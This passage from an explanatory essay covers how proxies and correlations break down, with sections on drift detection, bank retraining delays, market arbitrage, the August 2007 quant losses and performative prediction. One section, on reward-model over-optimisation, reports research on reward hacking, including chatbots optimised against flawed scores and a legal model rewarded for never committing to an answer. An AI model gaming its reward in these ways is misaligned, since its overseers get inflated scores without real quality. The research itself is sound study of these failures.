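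Other results mostly agree. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), Heindrich, Torr and colleagues looked for SAE features that indicate whether a question is answerable. On familiar data, the best features were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. On other datasets, the features ranged from almost random to better than the probes. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a refusal feature that researchers found using chat data and that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

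One explanation is that SAEs learn the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features in artificial data, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on new combinations of familiar concepts, such as concept 1 with 3 after training on 1 with 2 and 2 with 3. An SAE represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and many of the learned directions were substantially wrong. Running a new search for the best features for each input did not make up for these errors, but the same search with the correct directions recovered the concepts almost perfectly. Better training may therefore help. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports more accurate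 probes and equal or better removal of spurious correlations after a change to the training objective.

Marks, who has used SAE features to remove spurious correlations, disputes that the probing experiments show a weakness of SAEs in particular. He argues that even a perfect set of features might not make probes generalise better, and that a fairer test would let people choose or exclude features based on what they mean. Selecting features this way could help when no data separate the proxy from the true feature, as in the restaurant reviews where every positive review mentioned the ambiance. A DeepMind researcher replied that if SAE probes perform much worse than linear probes, that still suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concept.

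Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can help people find a proxy. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that an SAE feature for punctuation separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. But they could reach the same conclusion without an SAE, by checking which words and symbols most activated an ordinary logistic regression.

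### A drift detector that uses outcomes

Once outcomes arrive, the hospital can monitor the model's errors directly. A sequential drift detector updates after every outcome and raises an alarm when errors have become more common. The Page–Hinkley test is a simple example. Let e_i be 1 if prediction i was wrong and 0 if it was right, and let ē_i be the average error up to that point. The detector keeps a running sum:

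m_t = Σ_{i ≤ t} (e_i − ē_i − δ)

It raises an alarm when m_t exceeds its lowest value so far by more than a threshold λ. The tolerance δ makes the sum drift downwards while the error rate is stable, so ordinary runs of errors rarely trigger an alarm.

Suppose a model has been wrong in 10% of 1,000 cases, with δ = 0.05 and λ = 10. While nothing changes, each case lowers the sum by 0.05 on average. If a proxy then breaks and the error rate rises to 30%, each case adds about 0.30 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. The new errors also raise the average ē_i, which slows the sum's growth slightly, so the alarm comes after roughly 70 cases. A rise to 14% would stay within the tolerance δ and probably never trigger an alarm. Lowering δ or λ would make the detector more sensitive but cause more false alarms.

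The detector needs to know whether each prediction was right, so it has to wait for the outcome. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) gives each case i a time o_i at which its outcome arrives. At time t, only cases with o_i ≤ t are available as training data. If the outcome never arrives, o_i is infinite, as when a bank turns down a loan applicant and never learns whether they would have repaid.

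When outcomes are slow or expensive to obtain, people can label a small sample by hand. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) presents a detector, CDSeer, and reports that it found concept shifts more accurately than an earlier method with much less labelling.

### Label delay and deployment delay at a bank

Label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of the true outcome. A retrained model may then need further checks before it goes live. *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the old model keeps making predictions on the changed data in the meantime.

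In a 2024 workshop paper, *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues measured the effect of these delays at BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. The bank's model predicts whether a transaction will be accepted or refused. Outcomes typically arrive after 10 days, and the bank takes another 28 days to validate and deploy a new model. Even if a detector caught a change from the first outcome after it, the old model would stay in use for 38 days and process about 20,000 transactions.

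The researchers replayed 1,093,587 transactions spanning 5.6 years to compare periodic retraining with three kinds of detector. Data-based detectors monitor the model's inputs, error-based ones its mistakes, and predictive ones either monitor its uncertainty or estimate its accuracy without knowing the outcomes. The production model was too sensitive to share, so the study used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, built to the bank's instructions.

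They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between yes-or-no predictions and outcomes. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. At this bank, a difference of 0.01 corresponds to about 3,000 transactions.

The best MCC of any strategy was 0.5909 without delays and 0.5871 with realistic ones. According to the abstract, ignoring delays overstates by up to 39.86% how well the detectors limit the loss of performance. This figure matches the two scores if a model that is never retrained has an MCC of about 0.578, because retraining then adds 0.0133 without delays and 0.0095 with them. The 39.86% therefore corresponds to a small difference in overall accuracy, equivalent to roughly 1,100 transactions.

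Delays also changed which detector did best, from a version of the Page–Hinkley test to HDDM-W, an error-based detector that gives recent cases more weight. HDDM-W triggered 32 retrainings and outperformed the best periodic schedule, which used 136. When at most seven retrainings were allowed, a fixed schedule did better.

Simonetto and colleagues also counted the detector settings that no other method beat on both accuracy and number of retrainings. With delays, all 17 of HDDM-W's best settings met this standard, compared with none of the 25 best settings of a detector based on statistical tests of the inputs. Only one of the 11 best settings for monitoring uncertainty met it, and one of the four best for estimating accuracy. On an electricity price dataset with shorter delays, however, all four of the best uncertainty settings met the standard, so the value of monitoring uncertainty depends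 on the application.

Choosing the model's settings carefully before the first deployment raised the MCC by about 0.02, roughly twice the gain from retraining under realistic delays. When the researchers applied the bank's delays to the electricity data, no retraining schedule did better than keeping the original model, possibly because conditions had changed again by the time each new model was ready.

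Shorter label delays usually help, but not always. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) reports that removing the delay improved its system's overall score on one group of data streams and lowered it on another.

### Keeping or dropping a proxy

Retraining is slow partly because it needs new outcome data. A bank or hospital can validate a model that doesn't use the proxy in advance and switch to it without new outcome data, but it is difficult to know when to switch.

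Zuo and Wang propose an algorithm, environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS), that learns this from past environments:

1. Fit a separate predictor for each candidate set of inputs, using the data from all training environments.
2. For each environment, summarise the inputs, for example by their standard deviations and correlations, and record the error of every predictor.
3. Learn a rule that chooses a predictor from the summary and has the lowest average error across environments.
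4. In a new environment, calculate the summary from the inputs alone and apply the rule.

In the linear simulation, the rule was a small decision tree. EACS had an average test MSE of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using the proxy and 3.38 for never using it.

EACS can learn when to drop a proxy only if the proxy broke in some of its training environments. When none of them had a shift, its error was 2.42, the same as for always keeping the proxy. The training breaks need not be as severe as later ones, since the error was 2.10 with training shifts only half as strong as the largest test shifts. When outcomes had little noise, five environments for each type of shift were nearly as good as 20. But with very noisy outcomes, five per type led to an error of 2.80, worse than the 2.49 for always keeping the proxy.

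Zuo and Wang also applied the method to two real datasets. The first contains 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with each day as an environment and four weather measurements as inputs. The second contains about 1.66 million US census records, with each state as an environment and income as the target. The table compares MSE on days or states not used in training. Anchor regression limits how much a model relies on relations that vary between environments. The contextual predictor adjusts every weight to the environment instead of just choosing inputs.

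| Method | Bicycle rentals | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, all inputs | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 | – |
| EACS | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

EACS had 3.7% less error than ordinary regression for bicycle rentals and 0.4% less for income. The income difference is small compared with the variation between groups of states. Invariant causal prediction found no set of weather inputs with a stable relation to rentals, so it predicted the same value for every hour, apart from adjustments for weekends and holidays.

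The contextual predictor did best on both datasets, but its flexibility can be risky. When Zuo and Wang replaced its learned summary of each state with a fixed one, its average error on the income data rose to 1.18. Most of the increase came from Alaska, whose summary was far outside the range of the other states. The predictor's error on Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for EACS and 0.78 for ordinary regression. EACS is safer in such cases because it can only choose or average existing predictors.

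Neither method can distinguish a noisy proxy from a more variable hidden cause. When Zuo and Wang included both shifts in a simulation, EACS dropped the proxy equally often under each, so its error fell between those of the two fixed models. EACS also needs a batch of patients to calculate the summary, so it doesn't work on a single case.

A hospital whose records contain no failures of the creatinine test could simulate some by adding noise to past readings and treating the altered data as extra environments. The rule would then learn to recognise only the kinds of failure that the hospital simulated.

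## How arbitrage makes and breaks correlations in markets

In financial markets, unlike when a blood test stops tracking kidney function, someone can often make money by restoring a correlation that has broken down. If two prices move out of line with each other, traders can buy the cheaper asset and sell the more expensive one, which pushes the prices back together. This trading, called arbitrage, makes some correlations extremely reliable. It also weakens others, and in August 2007 it probably caused strategies with little in common to lose money in the same week.

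### Put-call parity

A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price K on a fixed date, and a put option is the right to sell it. Let C and P be the prices of a call and a put with the same K and the same date, one year from now. S is the share price and r is the interest rate. If the share pays no dividend during the year, put-call parity requires that

C + K/(1 + r) = P + S

In a year, a call plus K in cash will be worth K or the share price, whichever is higher, and so will a put plus a share.

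Suppose the share costs $100, K is $100, the interest rate is 5% and the put costs $6. The call should then cost $10.76. If it costs $12, a trader can sell it and make three other trades at the same time:

| Trade | Cash today | In a year, share at $130 | In a year, share at $70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the call | +12.00 | −30 | 0 |
| Buy the put | −6.00 | 0 | +30 |
| Buy the share | −100.00 | +130 | +70 |
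| Borrow $95.24 | +95.24 | −100 | −100 |
| Total | +1.24 | 0 | 0 |

The trader keeps $1.24 today and owes nothing in a year, whatever the share price is then. As other traders seek the same profit, their sales lower the price of the call and their purchases raise the prices of the put and the share, until the gap is smaller than the cost of trading. If the call is too cheap, traders make the opposite trades, which include selling a borrowed share (short selling). When shares are hard to borrow, this kind of gap can last longer.

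Rearranging the equation shows what this does to correlations:

C − P = S − K/(1 + r)

If the interest rate stays the same, a $1 rise in the share price raises C − P by $1, regardless of why the share rose. The slope is the same in calm and turbulent markets, so the share price is an invariant predictor of C − P. The relation holds because traders have the money to enforce it.

### Predictors that shrink after publication

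Traders cannot exploit most market correlations without risk. For example, shares with a low price relative to the company's book value (its assets minus its debts) have earned higher returns on average, but someone who buys them and sells expensive shares short will lose money in many months. The ratio of book value to price may be a proxy for mispricing. If so, traders who use it will buy the cheap shares, which raises their prices and reduces the returns that the ratio predicts.

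The best-known test of this idea is by McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* They collected 97 characteristics that 80 academic studies had linked to later share returns. For most of them, they ranked US shares by the characteristic each month, bought the fifth with the higher expected returns and sold the opposite fifth short. They compared the returns of these portfolios in three periods:

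| Period | Average length | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| The original study's data | 323 months | 0.58% |
| After those data end, before publication | 56 months | 0.40% |
| After publication, up to 2013 | 156 months | 0.26% |

A predictor that researchers found by chance should stop working as soon as new data arrive, whether or not anyone publishes it. If the predictor instead reflects a real mispricing that traders learn about from the publication, most of the decline should come after publication. McLean and Pontiff use a regression that compares each predictor with its own past, and estimate that returns were 26% lower in new data before publication and 58% lower after it.

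They treat the 26% as the most that overfitting could explain, because some traders probably knew of the results before publication. Trading that followed publication would then account for at least 32 percentage points. Part of the decline could instead reflect cheaper trading over the decades, which makes all arbitrage easier. But when they compared predictors only with others in the same month, the decline after publication was still 53%.

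Other results also suggest that traders responded. After publication, trading volume rose in the shares that the predictors selected. Returns stayed higher for predictors that relied on shares that were costly to trade or risky to hold, as one would expect if cost limits arbitrage. Predictors with the highest original returns declined most, but this doesn't help separate the explanations, because traders would choose those predictors first and their original returns are also the most likely to be partly due to luck.

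### Overfitting or arbitrage?

Overfitting's contribution is less certain than the overall decline. A draft of the same paper, McLean and Pontiff (2013), used 82 predictors and put the two declines at about 10%, which was not statistically different from zero, and 35%. The difference between the declines was similar in the draft (25 percentage points) and the published version (32), but the upper limit on overfitting more than doubled between them.

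Overfitting alone does not explain the timing well, because returns from chance findings should drop as soon as the original data end. Instead, returns were about as high as before for the first 12 months. Monthly returns then fell by more than 0.2 percentage points, stayed near that level until two years after publication, and fell further in the third and fourth years. This delay could arise because traders may take years to read a paper and act on it. McLean and Pontiff warn, however, that estimates for such short periods are imprecise.

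Later studies disagree about how many predictors were real in the first place. *Replicating Anomalies* (Hou, Xue and Zhang, 2020) tested 452 predictors and found that 65% were not statistically significant after reducing the influence of very small companies. *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) concluded that most predictors do replicate, including in data from other countries. Some of the predictors that failed in the first study may be real but work only among tiny companies, where trading is so expensive that arbitrage can't remove the mispricing.

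Chen and Zimmermann (2020) estimated the effect of selective publication directly from the distribution of published results and found that it inflated returns by only about 12%. If they are right, overfitting explains less than half of the 26% decline before publication, and arbitrage may have started before the publication date.

### The cost of finding mispricing

On any of these estimates, the average predictor kept some of its value after publication. In 1980, Grossman and Stiglitz gave a general reason why some mispricing has to remain. If prices already reflected all information, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and prices would then stop reflecting the information.

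Suppose research on a group of shares costs $1 million a year and a trader can invest $100 million based on it. The research is worth paying for only if it adds at least 1% to the annual return. Traders enter while the gain is larger than that and stop when their trades have reduced it to 1%. The remaining correlation can be stable and well known and still offer no profit after costs.

### Arbitrageurs who lose their funding

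Shleifer and Vishny described a different obstacle in 1997. Arbitrageurs mostly trade with other people's money, and they can lose some of it if a mispricing grows before it disappears. Their investors see the loss but can't easily tell whether the opportunity has improved or the manager was wrong. If the investors withdraw their money, arbitrageurs have to close positions just when those positions offer the highest future return.

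Borrowing makes this worse. Suppose a fund has $20 million of capital, buys $80 million of underpriced shares and sells $80 million of overpriced ones short. Its positions total $160 million, so its leverage is 8:1. If the underpriced shares then lose 5% relative to the overpriced ones, the fund loses $4 million, a fifth of its capital. With $16 million left, the fund can hold only $128 million of positions at 8:1, so it has to close a fifth of its original positions. If investors also withdraw $4 million, it has to close two fifths.

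To close its positions, the fund sells the shares that are already too cheap and buys back those that are too expensive, so its trades now increase the mispricing. Other funds with the same positions then lose money and may have to close them too.

### The statistical limit of arbitrage

Even arbitrageurs with ample funding and research budgets have to work out which shares are mispriced. They do this by using past returns to estimate each share's alpha, which is its average return beyond what its risk would justify. Da, Nagel and Xiu (2024) show in *The Statistical Limit of Arbitrage* that when alphas are small and few shares have one, estimation errors prevent even the best machine-learning methods from exploiting all of them.

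A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 shares have alphas that vary around zero with a standard deviation a of 0.2% a month. The rest of each share's return is independent noise with a standard deviation σ of 10%. The Sharpe ratio, a common measure of performance, is the average return above the interest rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. A trader who knew every alpha could reach an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.2, which is very high.

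A trader who has to estimate the alphas from T months of data can reach only a fraction of that:

a / √(a² + σ²/T)

With 20 years of data, the typical error in each estimate is 0.65%, three times the size of a typical alpha. The fraction is 0.30, which is also the correlation between the estimated and true alphas, and the Sharpe ratio falls to 0.65. If only 100 of the 1,000 shares have an alpha and the trader doesn't know which, investing in proportion to the estimates gives a Sharpe ratio of about 0.07, compared with 0.69 with perfect knowledge.

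Chicago Booth's *Is There a Ceiling for Gains in Machine-Learned Arbitrage?* reports that Da and colleagues put the best Sharpe ratio arbitrageurs can achieve at 0.5. Mispricing can therefore last even when arbitrageurs have enough capital and skill. In an example with 1,000 alphas, 80 years of data would raise the Sharpe ratio to about 1.15, but only if the alphas stayed the same throughout.

Quantitative strategies also respond weakly to prices even when they use well-known predictors. Davis (2023), in *The Elasticity of Quantitative Investment*, calculated how twelve published methods for choosing portfolios would react to a price change. On average, a 1% rise in a share's price made them hold 3.4% fewer shares, whereas some classic theoretical models imply a reaction more than a thousand times as strong. Many of the predictors, such as a company's profitability, do not depend on the share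 price at all. Others do, but a 1% change in price does little to predict next month's return, whereas a 1% gap in put-call parity is an almost certain profit.

### Crowding

Traders who use the same predictors end up with similar portfolios. This crowding can create a correlation between assets that have no other connection. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) gives an extreme example, in which many hedge funds buy shares with odd identification numbers and sell short those with even numbers. The numbers have nothing to do with the companies, but if one large fund closes its positions quickly, the odd-numbered shares fall, the even-numbered ones rise, and every fund with this strategy loses money.

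Published predictors show a milder version of this effect. The returns of McLean and Pontiff's 97 portfolios had an average correlation of only 0.03 with each other. After a predictor was published, its portfolio became more correlated with those of other published predictors and less correlated with those of predictors still unpublished. One interpretation is that the same arbitrageurs were now trading all the published ones. An investor who had spread money across several seemingly independent predictors would then have been less diversified than past data suggested.

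Crowding can also increase leverage. Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy that bought the previous day's worst-performing US shares and sold the best-performing ones short, in proportion to how far each had moved from the average. The strategy profits when these price moves reverse. Before trading costs, which would have been very large, its average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998 and 0.13% in 2007. Over the same years, much more money flowed into funds with related strategies. As the mispricing shrank, the funds that traded on it became more fragile, because a fund would have needed leverage of almost 9:1 to earn as much in 2007 as in 1998.

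### August 2007, day by day

In early August 2007, several successful hedge funds that chose shares by computer suffered record losses. They typically balanced purchases with short sales so that a general rise or fall in the market would hardly affect them. The table shows how Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy performed that week. Monday's figures are calculated from their total for the week.

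| Day | Without extra leverage | With 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | about +0.5% | about +2% |
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The three-day loss was 7.6 times the standard deviation implied by the strategy's 2006 returns. A second paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2008), used data on individual trades to track five other portfolios. Three were value portfolios, which bought shares that were cheap relative to book value, earnings or cash flow. Two were momentum portfolios, which bought shares with rising prices or earnings. Each portfolio also sold short shares with the opposite characteristics.

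The value portfolios had been falling since the start of July, while the momentum portfolios rose. On Wednesday 1 August, between about 10:45 and 11:30 a.m., the portfolios based on book value and earnings dropped suddenly while the other three gained a little. On the next two days, all three value portfolios lost money.

On Monday 6 August, another wave of unusual trading lasted from the market's opening until about 1 pm. By Tuesday evening, a fund with 8:1 leverage in the book-value portfolio would have lost 24% since the morning of 1 August. Yet US shares as a whole rose on both Tuesday and Wednesday.

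On Wednesday the losses spread to the momentum portfolios. Value and momentum had moved in opposite directions in July, so a fund might have expected one to offset the other, but both lost money. With 8:1 leverage, the price-momentum portfolio would have lost about 31% over Wednesday and Thursday. The wider market did not fall sharply until Thursday, when the S&P 500 lost almost 3%.

On Friday all five portfolios recovered nearly everything they had lost since Monday. A fund's own recovery depended on how it had managed its positions during the week. If the daily returns in the table are compounded, a fund that reset its leverage to 8:1 every evening would have ended the week down about 5.5%. If it had halved its positions on Thursday evening, it would have missed half of Friday's gain and ended down about 15%. The press reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30% at some of the most consistently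 profitable funds.

### What is inference in this account

Khandani and Lo observed prices and trading volumes, but not the funds' trades. They infer that one or more large funds closed their positions quickly, which moved prices against funds with similar holdings, and that those funds then sold too. They suggest that the first seller may have needed cash because of losses on US mortgages, but they have no direct evidence of this. They also say that several managers may have decided to reduce their leverage without realising how many others held the same shares.

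The evidence for a wave of forced or hurried sales is indirect but fairly strong. News about the companies could not explain losses confined to one type of fund, and prices would probably not have recovered by Friday if investors had learned something lasting. The 2008 paper also reports that in early August, shares' rankings on the five measures explained more than 10% of the differences in how heavily shares traded, compared with at most 5% before July. We would expect this if funds were closing portfolios built on such measures, though it doesn't identify the funds or their reasons.

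In their 2008 paper, Khandani and Lo also propose that short-term traders made the losses worse by withdrawing. These traders normally buy what others are rushing to sell and profit when the price recovers. A simulation of this strategy, which bought the shares that had fallen most in the last five minutes and held them for an hour, lost an average of 0.62% per trade on 8 August. Such losses would give these traders a reason to stop, and the price moves are consistent with fewer of them in the market. But heavy selling alone could have caused the same losses, so Khandani and Lo call the withdrawal a conjecture.

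If Khandani and Lo's account is right, the estimate of risk failed while the predictors still worked, because past returns came from years in which no crowded group of funds had sold at once. The simulated strategy had shown no sign of stress even in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management, nearly collapsed. Khandani and Lo suggest that fewer funds combined bonds with this kind of share trading in 1998, and that the funds trading shares this way had less money and less leverage. A model fitted to returns from 1998 would therefore have missed the danger that had built up by 2007.

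The mispricing that ruined some funds was very profitable for anyone who still had money to invest. In the 2008 simulations, a portfolio that bought the day's losing shares and shorted its winners at the close on 8 August gained 8.2% in five days without extra leverage, and one formed a day later gained 9%. Arbitrage corrects relative prices when traders have capital, but when many of them lose capital at once, their sales can push prices further out of line.

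## How feedback on learned models differs from arbitrage

A trader who sells an overpriced option makes a profit and lowers its price at the same time. Exploiting a weakness in a fixed model does not correct it, because the model's weights stay the same while it is in use. Suppose a bank's credit model uses on-time phone bill payments as a proxy for reliability. Anyone who discovers this can pay their phone bills on time for a few months and then apply for a loan. The thousandth person to do so gets the same score as the first.

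Exploiting a model can make its error larger. Suppose 1,000 applicants have a good phone record and 900 of them would repay a loan. Another 500 people, of whom 300 would repay, then improve their phone records to get a loan. The repayment rate in the enlarged group is now 80%, but the model still predicts 90%.

There may also be no one who profits from correcting the error. Applicants who benefit from it want it to last. The bank loses money on bad loans, but it still has to notice the losses, trace them to the model and retrain it. Rejected applicants produce no repayment data, so the bank can't use such data to find wrong rejections. Correction therefore depends on monitoring, complaints and retraining, all of which someone has to pay for.

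| | Mispriced asset | Fixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains by finding an error | Traders with enough capital | People who want a certain output, and the owner if someone reports the error |
| What moves in response | The price, with every trade | Sometimes the inputs, but not the model |
| How fast | Quickly for a nearly riskless gap, over years for some published predictors | At the next retraining, at least 38 days after a change at the bank in Luxembourg |
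| What stops correction | Trading costs, risk and loss of funding | Unnoticed errors, missing outcomes and the cost of retraining |

### Selecting on quality plus error

A reward model is a learned score that developers use to train another model. To build one for a chatbot, they typically collect pairs of answers, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and train the reward model to predict those choices. They then train the chatbot to give answers with high scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The true quality of an answer is the target Y, the score is the proxy X, and ε is the score's error:

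X = Y + ε

A simple way to use the score is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so selecting on the score selects for both. If Y and ε are independent and normal with mean 0, the expected quality of an answer with score x is

E[Y | X = x] = x · var(Y) / (var(Y) + var(ε))

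When quality and error have equal variances, half of any score is error on average. If both variances are 1, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average score of about 3.5, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 about 5.4. Expected quality therefore rises from 1.8 to 2.7, and expected error rises by the same amount.

This changes when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. The table compares normal errors with errors from a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom. In both cases, quality has a variance of 1 and the errors have a variance of 3.

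| Score | Expected quality, normal errors | Expected quality, heavy-tailed errors | Share of score due to error, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 59% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 | 83% |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 | 96% |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 99% |

Most heavy-tailed errors are small, so a modest score is a better sign of quality than it is with normally distributed errors. But a score of 10 nearly always comes from an extreme error, so someone who knew these figures would choose answers that score about 3 instead of the highest-scoring ones.

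Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails, the expected quality of answers scoring above a threshold falls back to the average for all answers as the threshold rises. If the errors have very light tails and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit.

Developers usually try to contain such errors by limiting the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's distribution of answers has moved from the original one. Kwa and colleagues show that this limit can fail. Suppose the original chatbot's answers score above t with probability 1/t³, and training raises that probability to 1/t. The average score rises by at least about 1, but the KL divergence is only 0.08 for t = 100 and 0.002 for t = 10,000. The chatbot's average score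 could therefore rise a lot while its answers stay almost the same and their quality does not improve.

The researchers tested two open reward models and found little sign of heavy tails. When they searched for text with extreme scores, they found only very improbable sequences. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. But they examined at most 30,000 random samples per model, which could easily miss an error that occurs once in a million answers. Their reassuring result for light tails also assumes that errors are independent of quality, which they say does not seem to hold in practice.

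### Measured over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes as selection gets stronger. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and validate proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3-series language models against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

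The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This is over-optimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score, R, followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly the proxy fails. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

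Independent normal errors cannot produce such a peak. Gao and colleagues think it arises mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy would keep rewarding length after extra length had stopped helping. The optimisation itself causes this distribution shift. It is a covariate shift, because people judge any given answer as they did before, but the relation between proxy score and quality still changes.

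Penalising KL divergence during training had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not do.

Later work found similar curves for training methods that skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. This study also measured the quality of answers without human ratings, using GPT-4 as the judge.

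*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model with a reward for surface features and no penalty for failing to reach a conclusion. The paper proves that never committing to an answer is the best strategy under such a reward. On 84 held-out cases, the trained model wrote longer answers with more citations and jargon, but they were no more correct.

Quality does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score makes the scores wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged, so selection works as well as before. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

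An invented example shows how quality can recover as n grows. Suppose each answer's score equals its quality, except that one answer in 1,000 has a glitch that adds 10 points to its score. If quality has a variance of 1, the top-scoring of n answers has an average quality of 2.3 when n is 100. The average falls to 0.9 when n is 3,000, because the top-scoring answer then usually has the glitch. It rises to 2.5 when n is 100,000, because about 100 answers have the glitch and the best of them gets the top score.

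Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the achievable gain depends on the amount of human feedback. In their theory, it grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons between answers and K is the limit on KL divergence. Once K exceeds about ln M, the data contain too little information to support further gains. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons, 300,000 instead of 600, would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%.

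The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold score did grow very slowly with M. For the smallest proxy, however, √(ln M) and ln M fitted the data almost equally well, explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation. With noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better for that proxy.

Aouad and colleagues also prove their result for a proxy that equals the expected quality given all the comparisons. With such a proxy, more optimisation can stop helping but cannot lower expected quality. The declines that Gao and colleagues found in their experiments therefore require both limited data and a proxy that scores unusual answers inaccurately.

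If every 1,000 sales narrowed the $1.24 gap in the put-call example by ten cents, the profit would be gone after about 12,400 sales. Training against a fixed reward model is more like trading at a price that never moves. A reward model that overrates long answers gives the same bonus to the millionth long answer as to the first, so training keeps favoring longer answers until someone stops it.

### Performative prediction and retraining

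Even if nobody is trying to exploit a model, people's reactions to its predictions can change the data. *Performative Prediction* calls a model's average loss on the data that result from its own deployment the performative risk:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

The parameters θ appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the distribution D(θ). A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has lower performative risk.

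A market example from Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, shows how retraining can reach a stable point or miss it. A signal X predicts a return Y, and before anyone trades on it, Y = X + ε. Traders then adopt a model that forecasts cX. Their trades move the price against the forecast, so the return becomes

Y = (1 − kc)X + ε

Here k = γα, where α is how widely traders adopt the model and γ is how strongly their trading affects the return. Ordinary regression on the new data gives a weight of 1 − kc. The stable weight is 1/(1 + k), but repeated retraining reaches it only if k is below 1:

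| Feedback k | Weight at the start and after each retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.50, 0.75, 0.63, 0.69 | Converges to 0.67 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | Cycles |
| 1.35 | 1, −0.35, 1.47, −0.99, 2.33 | Diverges |

When the weight is high, heavy trading weakens or reverses the signal, so the next model reduces or reverses its weight. That removes the trading that weakened the signal, which then looks strong again. Smaller adjustments can prevent these swings. At k = 1.35, moving only halfway to the newly fitted weight each time gives weights of 1, 0.33, 0.44 and 0.42, the last of which is close to the stable value of 0.43.

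*Performative Prediction* proves a more general condition. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

s < m / L

where s is how far the data distribution moves when the parameters change, m is the smallest curvature of the loss, and L is how strongly the loss gradient responds to changes in the parameters or data. In other words, people must react weakly enough. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) restates the result and notes that the convergence is linear, meaning that the remaining distance shrinks by at least a fixed proportion in each round. The loss of a neural network usually lacks the required curvature in its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) instead lets the distribution depend on the network's predictions, which makes sense because people react to predictions and not to weights.

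A stable model isn't necessarily the best one. In the market example, suppose trading on the forecast also makes returns noisier, adding 0.75c² to their variance. With k = 0.5, retraining still converges to a weight of c = 0.67, where the MSE is 0.33 above its original minimum. A weight of 0.5 would reduce this excess to 0.25. Retraining doesn't reach that weight because each round takes the extra noise as fixed, even though it comes from using the model.

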